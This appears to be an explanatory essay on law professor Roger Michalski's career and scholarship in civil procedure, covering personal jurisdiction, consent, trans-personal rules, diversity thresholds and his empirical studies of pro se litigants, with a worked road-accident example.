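# Roger Michalski: Career and Scholarship on Civil Procedure, Courts and Robot Defendants

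## Career, teaching and the basic terms of civil procedure

Roger Michalski is a law professor at the University of Oklahoma. His field is civil procedure, the rules for bringing, defending and deciding non-criminal lawsuits. Substantive law determines who owes what to whom, for example by making a careless driver liable for injuries he causes. Civil procedure determines which court can order him to pay, what the injured person must put in her complaint, and when the two sides must show each other their evidence.

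Most of his articles concern people, companies or governments in court, but one concerns machines. In *How to Sue a Robot*, Michalski (2018) asked how courts could handle lawsuits over the harm that autonomous trucks, robot surgeons and similar machines will cause, given that the law treats them as property and lets nobody sue them. Other legal scholars were already debating when a robot counts as negligent, whether a machine can be a witness, and whether it can create something that copyright protects. Michalski objected that all these debates assumed an answer to "the threshold procedural question of how to sue a robot". His interest in that question largely explains why he came to write about robots after eight years of publishing on pleading rules and transfers between federal courts.

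### Training and posts

Michalski came to law through political theory. He has a B.A. in philosophy and political science from the University of Rochester and a Ph.D. in political science from the University of Michigan, with a concentration in political theory and a minor in methodology. His 2009 dissertation, *Creon's Secretaries*, was already about procedure. He earned a J.D. at Berkeley after the doctorate, or perhaps while working on it; his CV of December 2025 gives no year for the J.D. At Berkeley he edited book reviews and essays for the *California Law Review* and articles for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Apart from his work on the technology journal, the CV lists almost nothing related to technology before the robot article.

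Before he taught law full time, Michalski was a deputy public defender in Bakersfield, California, representing criminal defendants who could not afford a lawyer. Most litigants in civil courts get no such help, and he later studied people who appear there without a lawyer as part of his research on court records. After Bakersfield he took a temporary post as a visiting assistant professor at Brooklyn Law School, where he taught civil procedure and international litigation and arbitration. His profile page there, *Roger Michalski*, also lists earlier undergraduate teaching in legal studies at Berkeley and political theory at Michigan. It gives his research interests as civil procedure, evidence, criminal procedure and administrative law, a wider range than he later pursued.

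The University of Oklahoma hired Michalski as an associate professor in 2015. He received the Board of Governors Faculty Award in 2018, became a full professor in 2020, and has held the Arch B. and Jo Anne Gilbert Professorship of Law since 2023. The College of Law's *Faculty and Staff* list still included him under that title in November 2026. He spent the fall of 2021 as a visiting research professor at the University of Colorado Law School. That fall he also had a $10,000 grant for a pilot study at the National Archives in Denver, toward a database of historic federal dockets, which are courts' running lists of what happens in each case.

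He teaches civil procedure, complex litigation and conflict of laws, which deals with disputes that touch more than one state or country. Most of his work for the profession has been in conflict of laws. He was chair-elect of the conflict-of-laws section of the Association of American Law Schools (AALS) in 2023 and its chair in 2024. He also started a workshop for new research in the field with Aaron Simowitz of Willamette University. Coyle's *SYMposium and Conflict of Laws Workshop* (2024) announced the first meeting for May 10, 2024 in Salem, Oregon, directly after a symposium that the AALS section co-hosted for the retiring conflicts scholar Symeon Symeonides. The workshop was planned for every two years, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *Conflict of Laws Workshop* (2025) invited papers for a "Second Annual" meeting in Norman, Oklahoma, the next spring. A third call, Lutzi's *Call for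 Papers* (2026), was posted that August for a meeting at the University of Pennsylvania on November 13, 2026, with Michalski again among the three organizers.

Michalski's December 2025 CV listed his casebook, *Modern Conflict of Laws, First Edition*, as under contract and due in 2026, and it has since come out. A casebook is the standard American law textbook, a collection of court decisions with notes and exercises. By August 2026 Aspen Publishing was offering the e-book for $272, though the bundle of print book and e-book was not in stock. Aspen acknowledges in its description that the subject has a reputation for being "technical and dry" and says the book remedies this with recent cases, on topics including abortion, IVF, climate change, guns and AI. Sales copy is weak evidence of a book's strengths, but it does show that AI has a place in his teaching materials eight years after the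 robot article.

### Suing over a road accident

Suppose a woman who lives in Oklahoma is driving through Kansas when a delivery truck runs a red light and hits her. The truck belongs to a company incorporated and headquartered in Texas, and an employee of the company is driving it. Her broken leg costs her $90,000 in hospital bills and lost wages.

She can sue the employee, whose carelessness caused the crash. She can also sue the company, because employers are generally liable for what their employees do on the job. The company is probably the defendant with the money to pay damages. Although it is not human, it is a legal person, meaning anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, or to sue and be sued. The truck is not a legal person, so even if the brakes had failed through no fault of the driver, she would have to sue a person or company responsible for the failure, such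 as the owner, the mechanic or the manufacturer.

Next she needs a state whose courts have power over that defendant. This power is called personal jurisdiction, and in the United States it usually depends on the defendant's ties to the state. Where the injured person lives matters much less than most people would guess.

The nineteenth-century test was territorial. Under *Pennoyer v. Neff* (1878), a state's courts had power over people and property inside its borders and little beyond them, which suited an economy of local businesses. The Supreme Court adopted a new test in *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945). Washington State wanted a Missouri shoe company to pay into its unemployment fund for the salesmen who worked there. The company had no office in Washington and argued that the state's courts had no power over it. The Court disagreed and held that a state may hear a case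 against an outsider who has "minimum contacts" with it, meaning ties strong enough to make the lawsuit there fair. Berman (2025) connects the new test to the spread of the car and of national industrial production, and argues that the Court has yet to find a coherent framework for the internet economy.

In judging how much contact with a state is enough, later decisions put weight on what the defendant chose to do. A 1958 decision that Michalski quotes required an act by which the defendant "purposefully avails itself" of the chance to operate in the state. A company that seeks business in another state can therefore expect to be sued there over harm that business causes. Courts there usually cannot hear a case against a defendant whose only link to the state is someone else's decision.

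For the woman with the broken leg, Texas is the safe choice. A company is "at home" where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, and the courts there can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. Kansas also works, because the company sent its truck there and her claim arises from that trip. Oklahoma is doubtful, even though she lives and works there and her doctors are there, because the company did nothing to her in that state. If it also makes deliveries in Oklahoma, she has an argument, but a weak one, because those deliveries had no part in the Kansas crash.

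Consent is another basis for personal jurisdiction. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), as *The Complexities of Consent to Personal Jurisdiction* recounts, five Justices held that a railroad had consented to be sued in Pennsylvania by registering to do business there. The decision rested on a Pennsylvania statute that gave registration this effect, and no other state had one quite like it, though some commentators expected the ruling to let many more plaintiffs avoid the minimum-contacts test. The injured driver would need a comparable statute in Oklahoma.

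Whichever state she chooses has both state and federal courts. A road accident is a matter of state law, and federal courts can usually hear it only under diversity jurisdiction, their power over state-law disputes between citizens of different states when more than a set amount, currently $75,000, is at stake. A corporation is a citizen of both the state where it incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. Her case qualifies because she is from Oklahoma, the company incorporated and has its principal place of business in Texas, and $90,000 is at stake.

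If she also sues the employee and he lives in Oklahoma, there is no diversity, because no plaintiff may be from the same state as any defendant. If she sues only the company and files in a Kansas state court, the company can generally move the case to the federal court in Kansas. It cannot do so if she files in a Texas state court, because the statute does not give that option to defendants sued in their home state. Choosing federal court would not let her sue the company in Oklahoma, because in a case like this a federal court there has no more power over the company than a state court does.

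A court must also decide which state's law applies. Some states let a driver who was half to blame for her own accident recover half her losses, and others give her nothing, so if a jury found that she had been speeding, the choice of law could be worth $45,000. The rules for making this choice are called conflict of laws. (The law-school course of that name is broader, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Using TLB to Teach Conflict of Laws (2026 Update)* (2026) includes personal jurisdiction and the enforcement of judgments in it.) Under the traditional American rule for accidents, courts applied the law of the place of injury, which here is Kansas. Many courts now follow the Restatement Second of 1971, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. For accidents, it applies the law of the state with "the most significant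 relationship" to the event and the parties, and the relevant facts include where a person lives and where a company does business. The institute's *Conflict of Laws* project is now preparing a third version.

A court applies the choice-of-law rules of its own state, and a federal court uses those of the state where it sits, so the driver's choice of courthouse may also determine which law applies. She also has to consider how she would collect the money. Suppose she sues in Oklahoma anyway, the company doesn't appear, and the judge awards her the full $90,000. The company's bank accounts are in Texas. Texas courts must normally honor another state's judgment, but the company can object there that the Oklahoma court never had jurisdiction over it. If the objection succeeds, she can't enforce the judgment.

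All of this can happen even if no one disputes who ran the red light. Her right to compensation is the same in Oklahoma and Texas, but suing in Texas would mean finding a lawyer there, traveling to hearings and presenting her Oklahoma doctors' evidence to a distant court. If her claim were worth $90,000, a lawyer might well take it for a share of the award, but at $9,000 she would have trouble finding one and would probably accept whatever the insurer offered or give up.

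There is also a reasonable argument for limiting where a defendant can be sued. A small Texas bakery with two vans should not have to defend itself in Maine because a visitor from Maine stepped in front of one of them in Dallas. One side has to travel, and the minimum-contacts test puts that burden on the defendant only if the defendant has done something to invite it. A person injured by an American company can always sue in at least one American forum, the company's home state, even if it is inconvenient.

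A foreign company may have no American home. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a man in New Jersey had lost four fingers to a metal-cutting machine made by an English company. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, and the lead opinion found that the company had done nothing in the state that showed an intent to benefit from its laws. The Court did not deny that the machine was dangerous or that its maker might owe him money. Michalski later based the opening example of his robot article on this case, and he predicts that an injured man with no American court open to him "likely will not sue at all". He gives no figures, but the prediction seems plausible, because a man with a damaged hand and medical bills would have to hire lawyers abroad and fight the manufacturer in its own country.

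## Theoretical work: whether every kind of party should face the same rules

Michalski's dissertation is subtitled *The Conceptual Foundations of the Procedural State*. Its main title refers to Creon, the king in Sophocles' *Antigone* who forbids Antigone to bury her brother and condemns her when she does. Creon's "secretaries" are presumably the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. Political philosophers have long asked why anyone should obey a state. Four years after the dissertation, Michalski put a narrower version of that question to lawyers, asking when a corporation has a duty to answer to a state's courts.

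### Corporate rights and the duty to appear in court

By 2013 a corporation could spend freely on elections in a state whose courts might have no power over it. In *Rights Come with Responsibilities* (2013), Michalski called this "a fundamental and dangerous mismatch". He argued that submitting to a state's courts is the most central political obligation, because without jurisdiction the state cannot enforce any other. He concluded that a company that claims a citizen's rights in a state should also submit to that state's courts.

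He starts with two centuries of legal history. In the early nineteenth century, judges regarded a corporation as something a state had made for limited purposes. Some states capped its capital, courts voided contracts that went beyond its charter, and it had no legal existence outside the state that created it. Later in the century, judges saw a corporation as a group of people who kept their rights when they went into business together, and in 1886 the Supreme Court accepted that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection covers corporations. As companies grew and their shareholders scattered, this view became hard to maintain, and courts began to treat the corporation as an entity in its own right that could even commit crimes.

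Corporations gained political rights last. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred them from campaigning in a referendum on a graduated income tax, after First National Bank of Boston, Gillette and three other companies challenged it. In 1986 the Court let a California utility keep consumer advocates' leaflets out of its billing envelopes. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended these rulings to corporate spending on elections.

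Judges had continued to ask whether a lawsuit in a given state would be fair and convenient for the corporate defendant. Michalski wants them to ask whether the defendant has an obligation to be there, and he turns to political philosophy for accounts of how such an obligation could arise. A person may owe the state obedience because she consented to it, openly or tacitly, because she is a member of the community, because she owes the state gratitude, because obedience has good consequences, or because she would have consented if asked. Michalski argues that applying any workable account to corporations requires considering which rights and freedoms the state gives them.

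His proposal is less radical than the theory behind it, because judges would keep the minimum-contacts test and count political activity as a contact. If a corporation made general use of political rights in a state, the state's courts would be more likely to have general jurisdiction, which is the power to hear any claim against it. Political activity closely related to a dispute would support specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with what the defendant did in the state.

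It was doubtful whether the Oklahoma driver injured in Kansas by a Texas company's truck could sue in her home courts. Suppose the company had paid for a campaign in Oklahoma against limits on truckers' working hours, and its driver ran the red light after twenty hours at the wheel. Under Michalski's approach, the injured driver could argue that the campaign was closely related to her claim. Even if the judge disagreed, the spending would be some evidence for general jurisdiction.

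I would expect the company's lawyers to attack the idea that Oklahoma had granted it anything.

The right to campaign comes from the federal Constitution. Massachusetts tried to withhold it from the Boston bank, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state. If a company owes its duty to whoever grants the right, it owes it to the United States as a whole, which doesn't help in choosing between Oklahoma and Texas. Michalski's best reply is that he also counts the exercise of rights, and a company that campaigns in Oklahoma is trying to shape Oklahoma's laws in particular.

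That answer works better for specific than for general jurisdiction. A New Yorker who donates to a Senate race in Georgia does not have to defend every lawsuit there, and it seems odd to treat corporations more harshly than people on the ground that they are like people. One of Michalski's footnotes contains a partial reply. A state's courts can usually gain power over a person if someone hands her the court papers while she is visiting, which is called "tag" jurisdiction. Courts cannot gain power over a corporation this way because it has no body, so it already avoids one burden that people bear.

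Michalski calls himself "agnostic" between full and reduced corporate personhood. He notes that his argument could also work in reverse, with judges reducing a corporation's rights to match the courts' limited power over it. He also cites the legal scholar Adam Winkler, who argued in 2007 that personhood was not central to the corporate speech cases. If Winkler is right, Michalski's history needs revising, but his proposal could still hold, since it requires only that corporations have political rights and use them.

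The Supreme Court soon moved the other way. *Ditching Daimler and Nixing the Nexus* (2023) recounts that the Court further limited jurisdiction over corporations in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014) to curb forum shopping, the search for a favorable court. Since then, general jurisdiction has normally required that a company be "at home" in the state or consent to suit there. No amount of campaign spending in Oklahoma by the Texas company would be enough, so the Court would have to change its position for this half of Michalski's proposal to work.

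### The same rules for unlike parties

Scholars had written a great deal about what corporate personhood means for substantive law, but much less about what it means for procedure. In *Trans-Personal Procedures* (2014), Michalski examined the procedural question and extended it to government agencies, labor unions and Native American tribes. He uses "trans-personal procedure" for the norm that the same procedural rules apply whoever the parties are. He describes this norm as the default, with exceptions throughout procedure that systematically help some kinds of party and hurt others.

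Deadlines are a simple example. A person or company sued in federal court ordinarily has 21 days to answer a complaint after receiving it, but the United States government has 60. One argument for the longer period is that a government lawyer may have to find out what happened in a distant office of a large agency. But a company with plants in six countries may have the same difficulty, and it starts with the same 21 days as a corner shop. If size is the reason for the extra time, the exception should also cover large companies.

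Identical rules can also affect parties unequally. In federal court, each side may ordinarily take ten depositions, which are interviews under oath before trial, and needs the other side's agreement or the judge's permission for more. If the injured driver suspects that the trucking company ignored warnings about its drivers' hours, she may want to question dispatchers, managers and other drivers in several cities. The company needs to question her and a few doctors, so only she is likely to reach the limit.

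Michalski objects to ad hoc departures from the trans-personal norm and to "blind adherence" to it, but not to the norm itself or even to its many exceptions. He argues that before choosing between a common rule and a special one, rule-makers need to understand how the choice affects the values that procedure should serve. This is hard to disagree with, partly because it commits him to so little. Someone who wants to abolish the government's 60 days and someone who wants to give them to every large company could both accept it.

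An older debate concerns trans-substantive procedure, the principle that the same rules apply to every kind of case. For example, federal lawsuits over a patent and a road accident both follow the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. According to *Legislative Transsubstantivity*, a growing number of commentators have asked whether this principle should bind rule-makers, and some think it prevents rules better suited to particular fields.

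Defenders of uniformity worry about ideologically driven rule-making, and their worry applies at least as strongly to rules for particular parties. If banks and borrowers have the same deadlines, the banks' lobbyists cannot get more time for their clients without getting it for borrowers too. The procedure scholar Robert Bone does not think rule-makers need a trans-substantive principle to keep them honest. As *Substance In and Out of Procedure* (2023) explains, he believes they can identify the values in substantive law through interpretation and fit the procedures to those values. Michalski could make a similar reply, but it would be harder to defend, because a special deadline for employers favors or burdens one side by design, while a special deadline for employment cases binds both workers and employers.

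### Conflicts between procedural values

Rule 1 of the Federal Rules directs judges to seek the "just, speedy, and inexpensive determination" of every case. In *The Clash of Procedural Values* (2018), Michalski asked what a judge should do when these aims conflict. Rule 1 does not rank them, and it omits accuracy, finality, simplicity, privacy and participation, all of which courts treat as important elsewhere.

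*Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* (1986) illustrates the difficulty. A woman blamed her husband's death on asbestos and sued companies that had made or sold it. One of them asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that she had no evidence he had been exposed to its products. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to disprove the exposure, and it quoted Rule 1 to show that summary judgment is an integral part of the federal system. Summary judgment saves time and money, but it can also end a claim that a trial would have shown to be valid. Rule 1 lists justice, speed and economy together but gives no standard for how much of one a court should give up for another.

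In other cases the Court has been more open about the drawbacks of its rules. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), it held that a corporation's principal place of business is normally its headquarters. It prioritized a simple test and accepted that the results would occasionally be counterintuitive.

Michalski describes a long shift among judges and rule-makers away from accuracy and toward saving time and money. He complains that nobody had asked the users of the courts whether they wanted this, so he mailed 1,200 paper surveys to federal judges, lawyers at large firms, in-house counsel at Fortune 500 companies, government lawyers, charities, unions, Native American tribes and pro se litigants (people without a lawyer). He used ordinary mail to raise the response rate and let people answer anonymously.

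He analyzed the answers by combining multidimensional scaling, which turns similarities in rankings into distances on a map, with circular regression, which predicts a direction instead of a quantity. He found that the groups broadly agreed that speed, cost and privacy were not especially important, but differed on what mattered most. Federal judges put fairness and participation first, large corporations chose accuracy and finality, and pro se litigants chose accessibility and simplicity.

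Michalski concludes that "procedure is not neutral", and that anyone who ranks procedural values is also ranking litigants. If a man without a lawyer misses a deadline, loses his case against a bank, and asks the judge to reopen it, the bank will want the matter closed, and he will want a system that a layman can use without losing everything over one mistake. A strict deadline would treat the two alike, but it would serve a value that large corporations rank highly at the expense of one that pro se litigants rank highly. The survey makes it more important to ask, as the 2014 article did, how uniform rules affect different values.

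Michalski acknowledges several of the survey's limits. He sampled group by group, so he cannot say what a typical litigant wants. He drew the charities from lists of the largest ones, which he calls "likely a mistake" because many of them work abroad and rarely litigate in the United States. The charities had the lowest response rate. He chose pro se litigants from recently closed cases, but many of the envelopes sent to them came back because they had moved. Those who replied probably had more settled lives than those who didn't.

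The finding about cost needs the most caution. A survey of litigants and their lawyers cannot reach the people whom cost kept out of court. A driver who gives up on a $9,000 claim because she cannot find a lawyer does not appear in any docket, and she might well have ranked cost first. In-house counsel at a Fortune 500 company, meanwhile, do not pay the bills themselves. The low ranking is decent evidence that people already in the system care more about other things, but it does little to show that litigation is cheap enough.

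One could also object that litigants' wishes should not determine the rules, any more than students' wishes should determine the exam. Michalski agrees that they should not be the only guide, but replies that it would be strange to design a system while deliberately ignoring what its users want and where they are vulnerable.

### Climate change and consent

Three of Michalski's recent titles concern climate change. He published *Civil Procedure for the Anthropocene* with Emily Taylor Poppe in the *Boston University Law Review* in 2024. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the age in which human activity dominates the planet's environment. His CV also lists a shorter piece, *The Federal Rules of Climate Change*, as forthcoming in 2025 in the *Cornell Law Review Online*, and a working paper called *The Climate Change Injunction*. The titles suggest that his focus has shifted from types of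 parties to a particular problem, but they don't indicate that he has changed his mind about trans-personal rules.

Michalski returned to personal jurisdiction in *Personal Jurisdiction's Aberrant Theory of Consent* (2025), published in the *American University Law Review*. He argues that courts now find consent where hardly anyone else would. A defendant can consent to a court's power without intending to, without knowing it, and by doing nothing, and cannot then withdraw or limit that consent. Courts also disregard differences in power between the parties. He points out that in other settings people insist that "no means no" and that silence is not agreement.

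Michalski gives the example of a sexual harassment lawsuit whose outcome may depend on whether the plaintiff's consent to sexual contact was free and informed. Yet the same court may hold her to a contract clause about where she can sue, even if her consent to that clause was neither free nor informed. He proposes a partial realignment, in which jurisdictional law would have to take account of changes in modern ideas of consent but would not have to follow every one.

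Michalski is reacting partly to the Supreme Court's decision in *Mallory*, which treated a railroad's business registration in Pennsylvania as consent to be sued there. Others have attacked the decision on different grounds. According to the Wake Forest Law Review, Justice Barrett objected in dissent that a state could now escape a constitutional limit simply by passing a statute. Jarvis observes in *Coerced Corporate Consent* that the Court never considered whether, or when, such a statute might coerce companies.

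This stricter view of consent is compatible with the 2013 article, in which Michalski wanted to make it easier to sue corporations in states where they use political rights. The stricter view could make it harder to sue a railroad in Pennsylvania, but a judge could stop pretending that the railroad had agreed to anything and ask whether its activities there gave it an obligation to appear. Michalski's emphasis mainly shifted from what corporations owe to what courts may infer from a signature or silence.

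The argument about consent is also much stronger for some parties than for others. An employee who signs a stack of forms on her first day may not know that one of them determines where she can sue, whereas a railroad has lawyers who can read Pennsylvania's registration statute. If courts demanded the same proof of informed consent for both, they would be protecting a party that can look after itself, which is the kind of result the 2014 article warned against.

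Transnational Litigation Blog's *Mallory, Consent, and Political Economy* suggests that a ruling against Pennsylvania's statute might have made arbitration agreements and contract clauses that choose a court easier to challenge, since both are open to similar complaints about fairness. Businesses would have their own objection to that, because they rely on these clauses to know where they may have to defend themselves. Michalski asks only for a partial realignment, so many of the clauses could presumably survive, especially those that two companies negotiated with lawyers on both sides.

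How far the law should move depends partly on facts. Michalski wants courts to take account of "how people out there in the world think about consent", and learning that means asking them. Close reading can show that judges use "consent" differently from everyone else, or that Rule 1 contains no ranking, but it can't show how many employees understand the clauses they sign, or how many injured people give up because the only court with power over a company is too far away. When Michalski wanted to know in 2018 what litigants valued, he wrote that "doctrinal work cannot answer this question" and sent out a survey by mail.

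## Empirical studies of courts and litigants

The 2018 survey recorded what people told Michalski they wanted from the courts. In most of his other empirical work he has used the courts' own records, from which he can count what plaintiffs, defendants and judges did. (The robot article came out in the middle of this run of studies and has no court data.)

### Stricter pleading rules

*A Closer Look at New Pleading in the Litigation Marketplace* recounts that for fifty years federal judges could reject a complaint as legally insufficient only if it was "beyond doubt" that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would entitle her to relief. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court added a requirement that plaintiffs state enough facts to make their claims plausible, and judges now disregard bare conclusions. The Oklahoma driver could no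 longer just write that the trucking company supervised its drivers carelessly. She would need details that are in the company's records, such as how long the trucker had been at the wheel.

Critics feared that people with good claims would lose them at this stage or never file. This is hard to test in federal court because the standard changed everywhere at once. But states set their own pleading standards, and they hear most of the country's civil cases. Michalski had written about a "Great Split" between federal and state standards in *Tremors of Things to Come* (2010), and he later used the split to study the change.

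*Twombly and Iqbal at the State Level* (Michalski and Wood, 2017) compares filings in Nebraska, which raised its pleading standard, with filings in as many as 12 states that kept theirs from 2006 to 2013. Filings rise and fall for many reasons, including the recession of those years, but a recession should affect the comparison states too, so a drop in Nebraska alone would suggest that the new standard caused it.

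Michalski and Wood found no such drop. Nebraska's plaintiffs filed as many lawsuits as before, and there was no significant change in the length of their complaints, the number of claims or how often they amended their complaints. Defendants did not file more motions to dismiss, and judges did not grant a larger share of them, though Michalski and Wood are less sure of these last two results because the data were more limited.

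This is better evidence about Nebraska than about federal courts. Nebraska was the only state in the comparison that changed its rule, so anything else particular to Nebraska in those years could have hidden an effect. State courts also hear many cases over unpaid debts and broken leases, where the plaintiff usually knows the facts before suing. *Twombly* was an antitrust case and *Iqbal* a civil rights case, and defendants in both fields often hold the evidence. Stricter pleading could badly hurt a small group of such plaintiffs without noticeably changing a state's totals.

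Research on the federal appeals courts gives some reason to suspect this. According to *Twiqbal*, Sean Farhang found that the number of opinions about whether a plaintiff's allegations were too conclusory rose starkly after *Iqbal* and peaked in 2014. But appeals judges can write more about a doctrine without trial judges dismissing more cases, so Farhang's count doesn't contradict the Nebraska result.

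### Transfers between federal courts

A plaintiff whose complaint survives may still lose her choice of court. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Supreme Court held that when a contract clause names the court for any dispute, federal judges should usually enforce it by transferring the case there. The new court then applies its own state's choice-of-law rules, so the clause can change the governing law as well as where the case is heard.

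In *Transferred Justice* (2016), Michalski studied federal transfers after that decision. He found that courts ordered many of them very quickly and without a hearing, in a broad range of cases, and often on their own initiative. Inexperienced plaintiffs had little time to object. Many transfers helped corporate defendants and sent individuals' cases far from the court they had chosen. Michalski concluded that transfers make litigation more efficient but frequently favor institutions at the expense of individuals.

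The speed is the more troubling finding and the easier to fix, since a judge could give the plaintiff notice and a few weeks to respond. The finding about who benefits is harder to interpret, because companies write most of the clauses and keep their witnesses and files at headquarters, so even a scrupulous judge would transfer many cases in their favor. A study of transfers also cannot establish that the plaintiffs would have done better in the first court.

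### Raising the money threshold

Congress set the money threshold for diversity jurisdiction at $500 in 1789 and has raised it in steps, most recently to $75,000 in 1996. In *The Million-Dollar Diversity Docket* (2022), Steven Gensler and Michalski, colleagues at Oklahoma, used hand-coded pleadings from 2,900 cases to predict the effect of raising it again to $250,000, $500,000 or $1 million.

They estimate that a threshold of $250,000 would remove about 20 percent of diversity cases and one of $500,000 about 33 percent. Even at $1 million, nearly 60 percent would remain.

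Suppose the driver with the broken leg asks for $60,000 for pain and suffering, which counts toward the threshold, on top of her $90,000 in losses. Her $150,000 claim qualifies for federal court today and would still qualify if the threshold were $125,000. If it were $250,000, she would have to sue in state court. If she chose Kansas, the company could no longer move her case to the federal court there, even though it may well have preferred that court.

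Gensler and Michalski found that higher thresholds would also change which cases remain. Contract cases would leave faster than injury cases, and federal judges would see fewer people without lawyers. Complex cases would make up more of the docket, including those in multidistrict litigation (MDL), which groups many related federal lawsuits before one judge for pretrial proceedings. Some parts of the country would lose more cases than others. These estimates bear on a concern from 1958, when Congress raised the threshold and a committee report warned against a figure so high that it would "convert the Federal courts into courts of big business".

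The main weakness of the estimates is that lawyers wrote those complaints under a $75,000 threshold. If Congress raised it to $250,000, the driver's lawyer could ask for $170,000 for pain instead of $60,000, and her claim would qualify again. A judge can reject the figure only if no reasonable jury could award that much. One federal appeals court accepted that a girl who cut her little finger on a tuna can might recover more than $75,000. After an earlier proposal to raise the threshold from $10,000 to $50,000, Judge Abner Mikva told Congress that lawyers "will erase the 1 and put in a 5". Plaintiffs who prefer state court have the opposite incentive and can ask for less, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the estimate.

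In *Altered Stakes*, Gensler and Michalski (2024) consider other ways Congress might choose which cases federal courts hear. The most practical idea, which others had already proposed, is to stop counting the damages that are hardest to value, such as pain and suffering, punitive damages and attorney's fees. The driver's claim would then count as $90,000, whatever her lawyer asked for, so a $125,000 threshold would keep her out of federal court.

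A 1988 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, indicates how much this could matter. It found that 59.3 percent of the cases it examined would clearly still qualify after the increase to $50,000, and that 31.1 percent would if only actual damages counted. Most of the difference consists of cases the study could not classify, so the number of qualifying cases might not fall by half, though the study's author suspected that many of the unclassified cases would no longer qualify.

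Gensler and Michalski acknowledge a drawback to the idea. The usual reason for diversity jurisdiction is to protect outsiders from local prejudice, and a jury that dislikes a Texas company can harm it more through an award for pain and suffering than through one for hospital bills. The change would also mainly affect injury cases, although leaving out attorney's fees would probably exclude some contract cases too.

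Their other ideas range from plausible to deliberately outrageous. Congress could set a default of $125,000 and let each state choose its own figure between $50,000 and $500,000. It could also allocate places in federal court by lottery or auction, or replace the minimum with a maximum so that only smaller cases got in. Gensler and Michalski don't want Congress to adopt any of these ideas immediately. They argue that choosing between a lottery and an auction requires deciding what the federal courts are for, and that Congress has avoided that question for a century by adjusting the minimum only for inflation. If the purpose is to protect litigants from local bias, it is hard to see why someone with $76,000 at stake needs that protection but someone with $74,000 doesn't.

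Congress is considering the question again. In April 2026, Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced the *Federal Diversity Jurisdiction Modernization Act of 2026*, which would raise the threshold to $500,000. Her office said it would relieve overstretched courts. Byrne (2026), in *Increasing the Price of Admission to Federal Court*, points out that $75,000 in 1996 is worth about $158,000 today, so the increase would go well beyond inflation. By the 2022 estimates, Lee's bill would remove about a third of diversity cases, and the exclusions would fall most heavily on contract disputes and people without lawyers. A Senate bill, the *Diversity Jurisdiction Inflation Adjustment Act*, would set the threshold at $150,000, roughly restoring its 1996 value, and adjust it as prices rise.

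### People without lawyers

Michalski used pro se litigants' addresses as data after his mailed survey failed to reach many of them. In *Mapping the Civil Justice Gap in Federal Court*, Michalski and Hammond (2022) studied who these litigants are by finding out where they live. A person without a lawyer has to give the court an address, usually a home address, which the clerk enters on the docket.

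They first collected addresses by hand but covered only a few districts. Then the legal scholar Jonah Gelbach gave them a database of about 2.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 to 2014. They left out prisoners, whose address is a prison, as well as immigration, bankruptcy and a few other kinds of case, and mapped about 200,000 litigants. They matched each address to census data, which in some parts of the analysis covered areas of only 600 to 3,000 people. The method relies on neighbors tending to resemble one another, so that a litigant from an area with many graduates is more likely than average to be a graduate.

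Michalski and Hammond found that pro se litigants, whom judges and lawyers often describe as a burden or a crisis, come from "profoundly ordinary" neighborhoods. In a typical year there were about seven for every 100,000 inhabitants, and this rate varied little with income or education. An extra $40,000 in a neighborhood's median earnings was associated with only one more pro se litigant per 100,000. A neighborhood where every adult had a bachelor's degree would have only two more per 100,000 than one where nobody did.

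Distance mattered much more, and for people far from a federal courthouse, it was the strongest predictor of how many would appear there pro se, or without a lawyer. A broad strip of counties from the Texas border to the Dakotas had fewer pro se litigants than its population would suggest, and many of them were defendants, who had not chosen to be in court. Neighborhoods with more nonwhite residents had more pro se litigants, even after controlling for income. Places where more people had health insurance had fewer, perhaps because insured people have less need to sue over medical bills.

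Michalski and Hammond acknowledge that their main limitation is having data on neighborhoods rather than individuals. A pro se litigant on a prosperous street could be its only poor resident. They think such people are unlikely to distort the results in the same direction across the country. That is reasonable for most variables, but less so for income, since lack of money is an obvious reason to go without a lawyer.

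A bigger problem is that they have no comparable data on people with lawyers. They suggest that residents of white neighborhoods find lawyers more easily, but they counted pro se litigants per inhabitant, not per lawsuit. If people in nonwhite neighborhoods have more reason to sue, for example over discrimination at work, they would file more cases both with and without lawyers. Researchers would need the home addresses of represented clients to separate the two explanations, but dockets normally give the lawyer's address instead.

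In a 2024 review on Jotwell (*The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*), a website where law professors recommend recent scholarship, Seth Endo praised the study as cautious and called it one of his "favorite sorts of articles". His biggest criticism was that it left more to explore. A harsh review would be unexpected there, given the site's purpose and the fact that Michalski has written for it himself. Endo also infers that pro se litigants are presumably no different from represented ones, a stronger conclusion than the data support.

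Both the article and the review say that people without lawyers account for more than a quarter of federal civil cases outside prisoner litigation. This is accurate but misleading, because the share jumped from about 11 percent in 2018 and 2019 to 53 percent in 2020, according to the article's first footnote. The number of such cases rose from 25,846 to 217,672 in one year, probably because of a mass of related filings or a change in record-keeping. One case in nine is a better guide to a normal year. The maps are unaffected because their data end in 2014.

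Michalski has used similar comparisons to study local government. In *Police Funding* (2020), he and Stephen Rushin compared local per-capita figures with national averages. In a 2021 follow-up, they found a strip where federal police grants were higher, much like the strip with few pro se litigants. He and Joshua Sellers also wrote *Democracy on a Shoestring* (2021), about paying for elections, which won the 2022 Distinguished Scholarship in Election Law Award from the Association of American Law Schools.

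In *The Pro Se Gender Gap* (2023), Michalski returned to ten years of federal civil dockets and found two men without lawyers for every woman without one. The ratio held for plaintiffs and defendants, in most subject areas, and across states and districts. He again excluded prisoners, whose cases would have widened the gap. Dockets don't record gender, so he presumably inferred it from first names. That would misclassify some people, but random errors would make the gap look smaller than it is.

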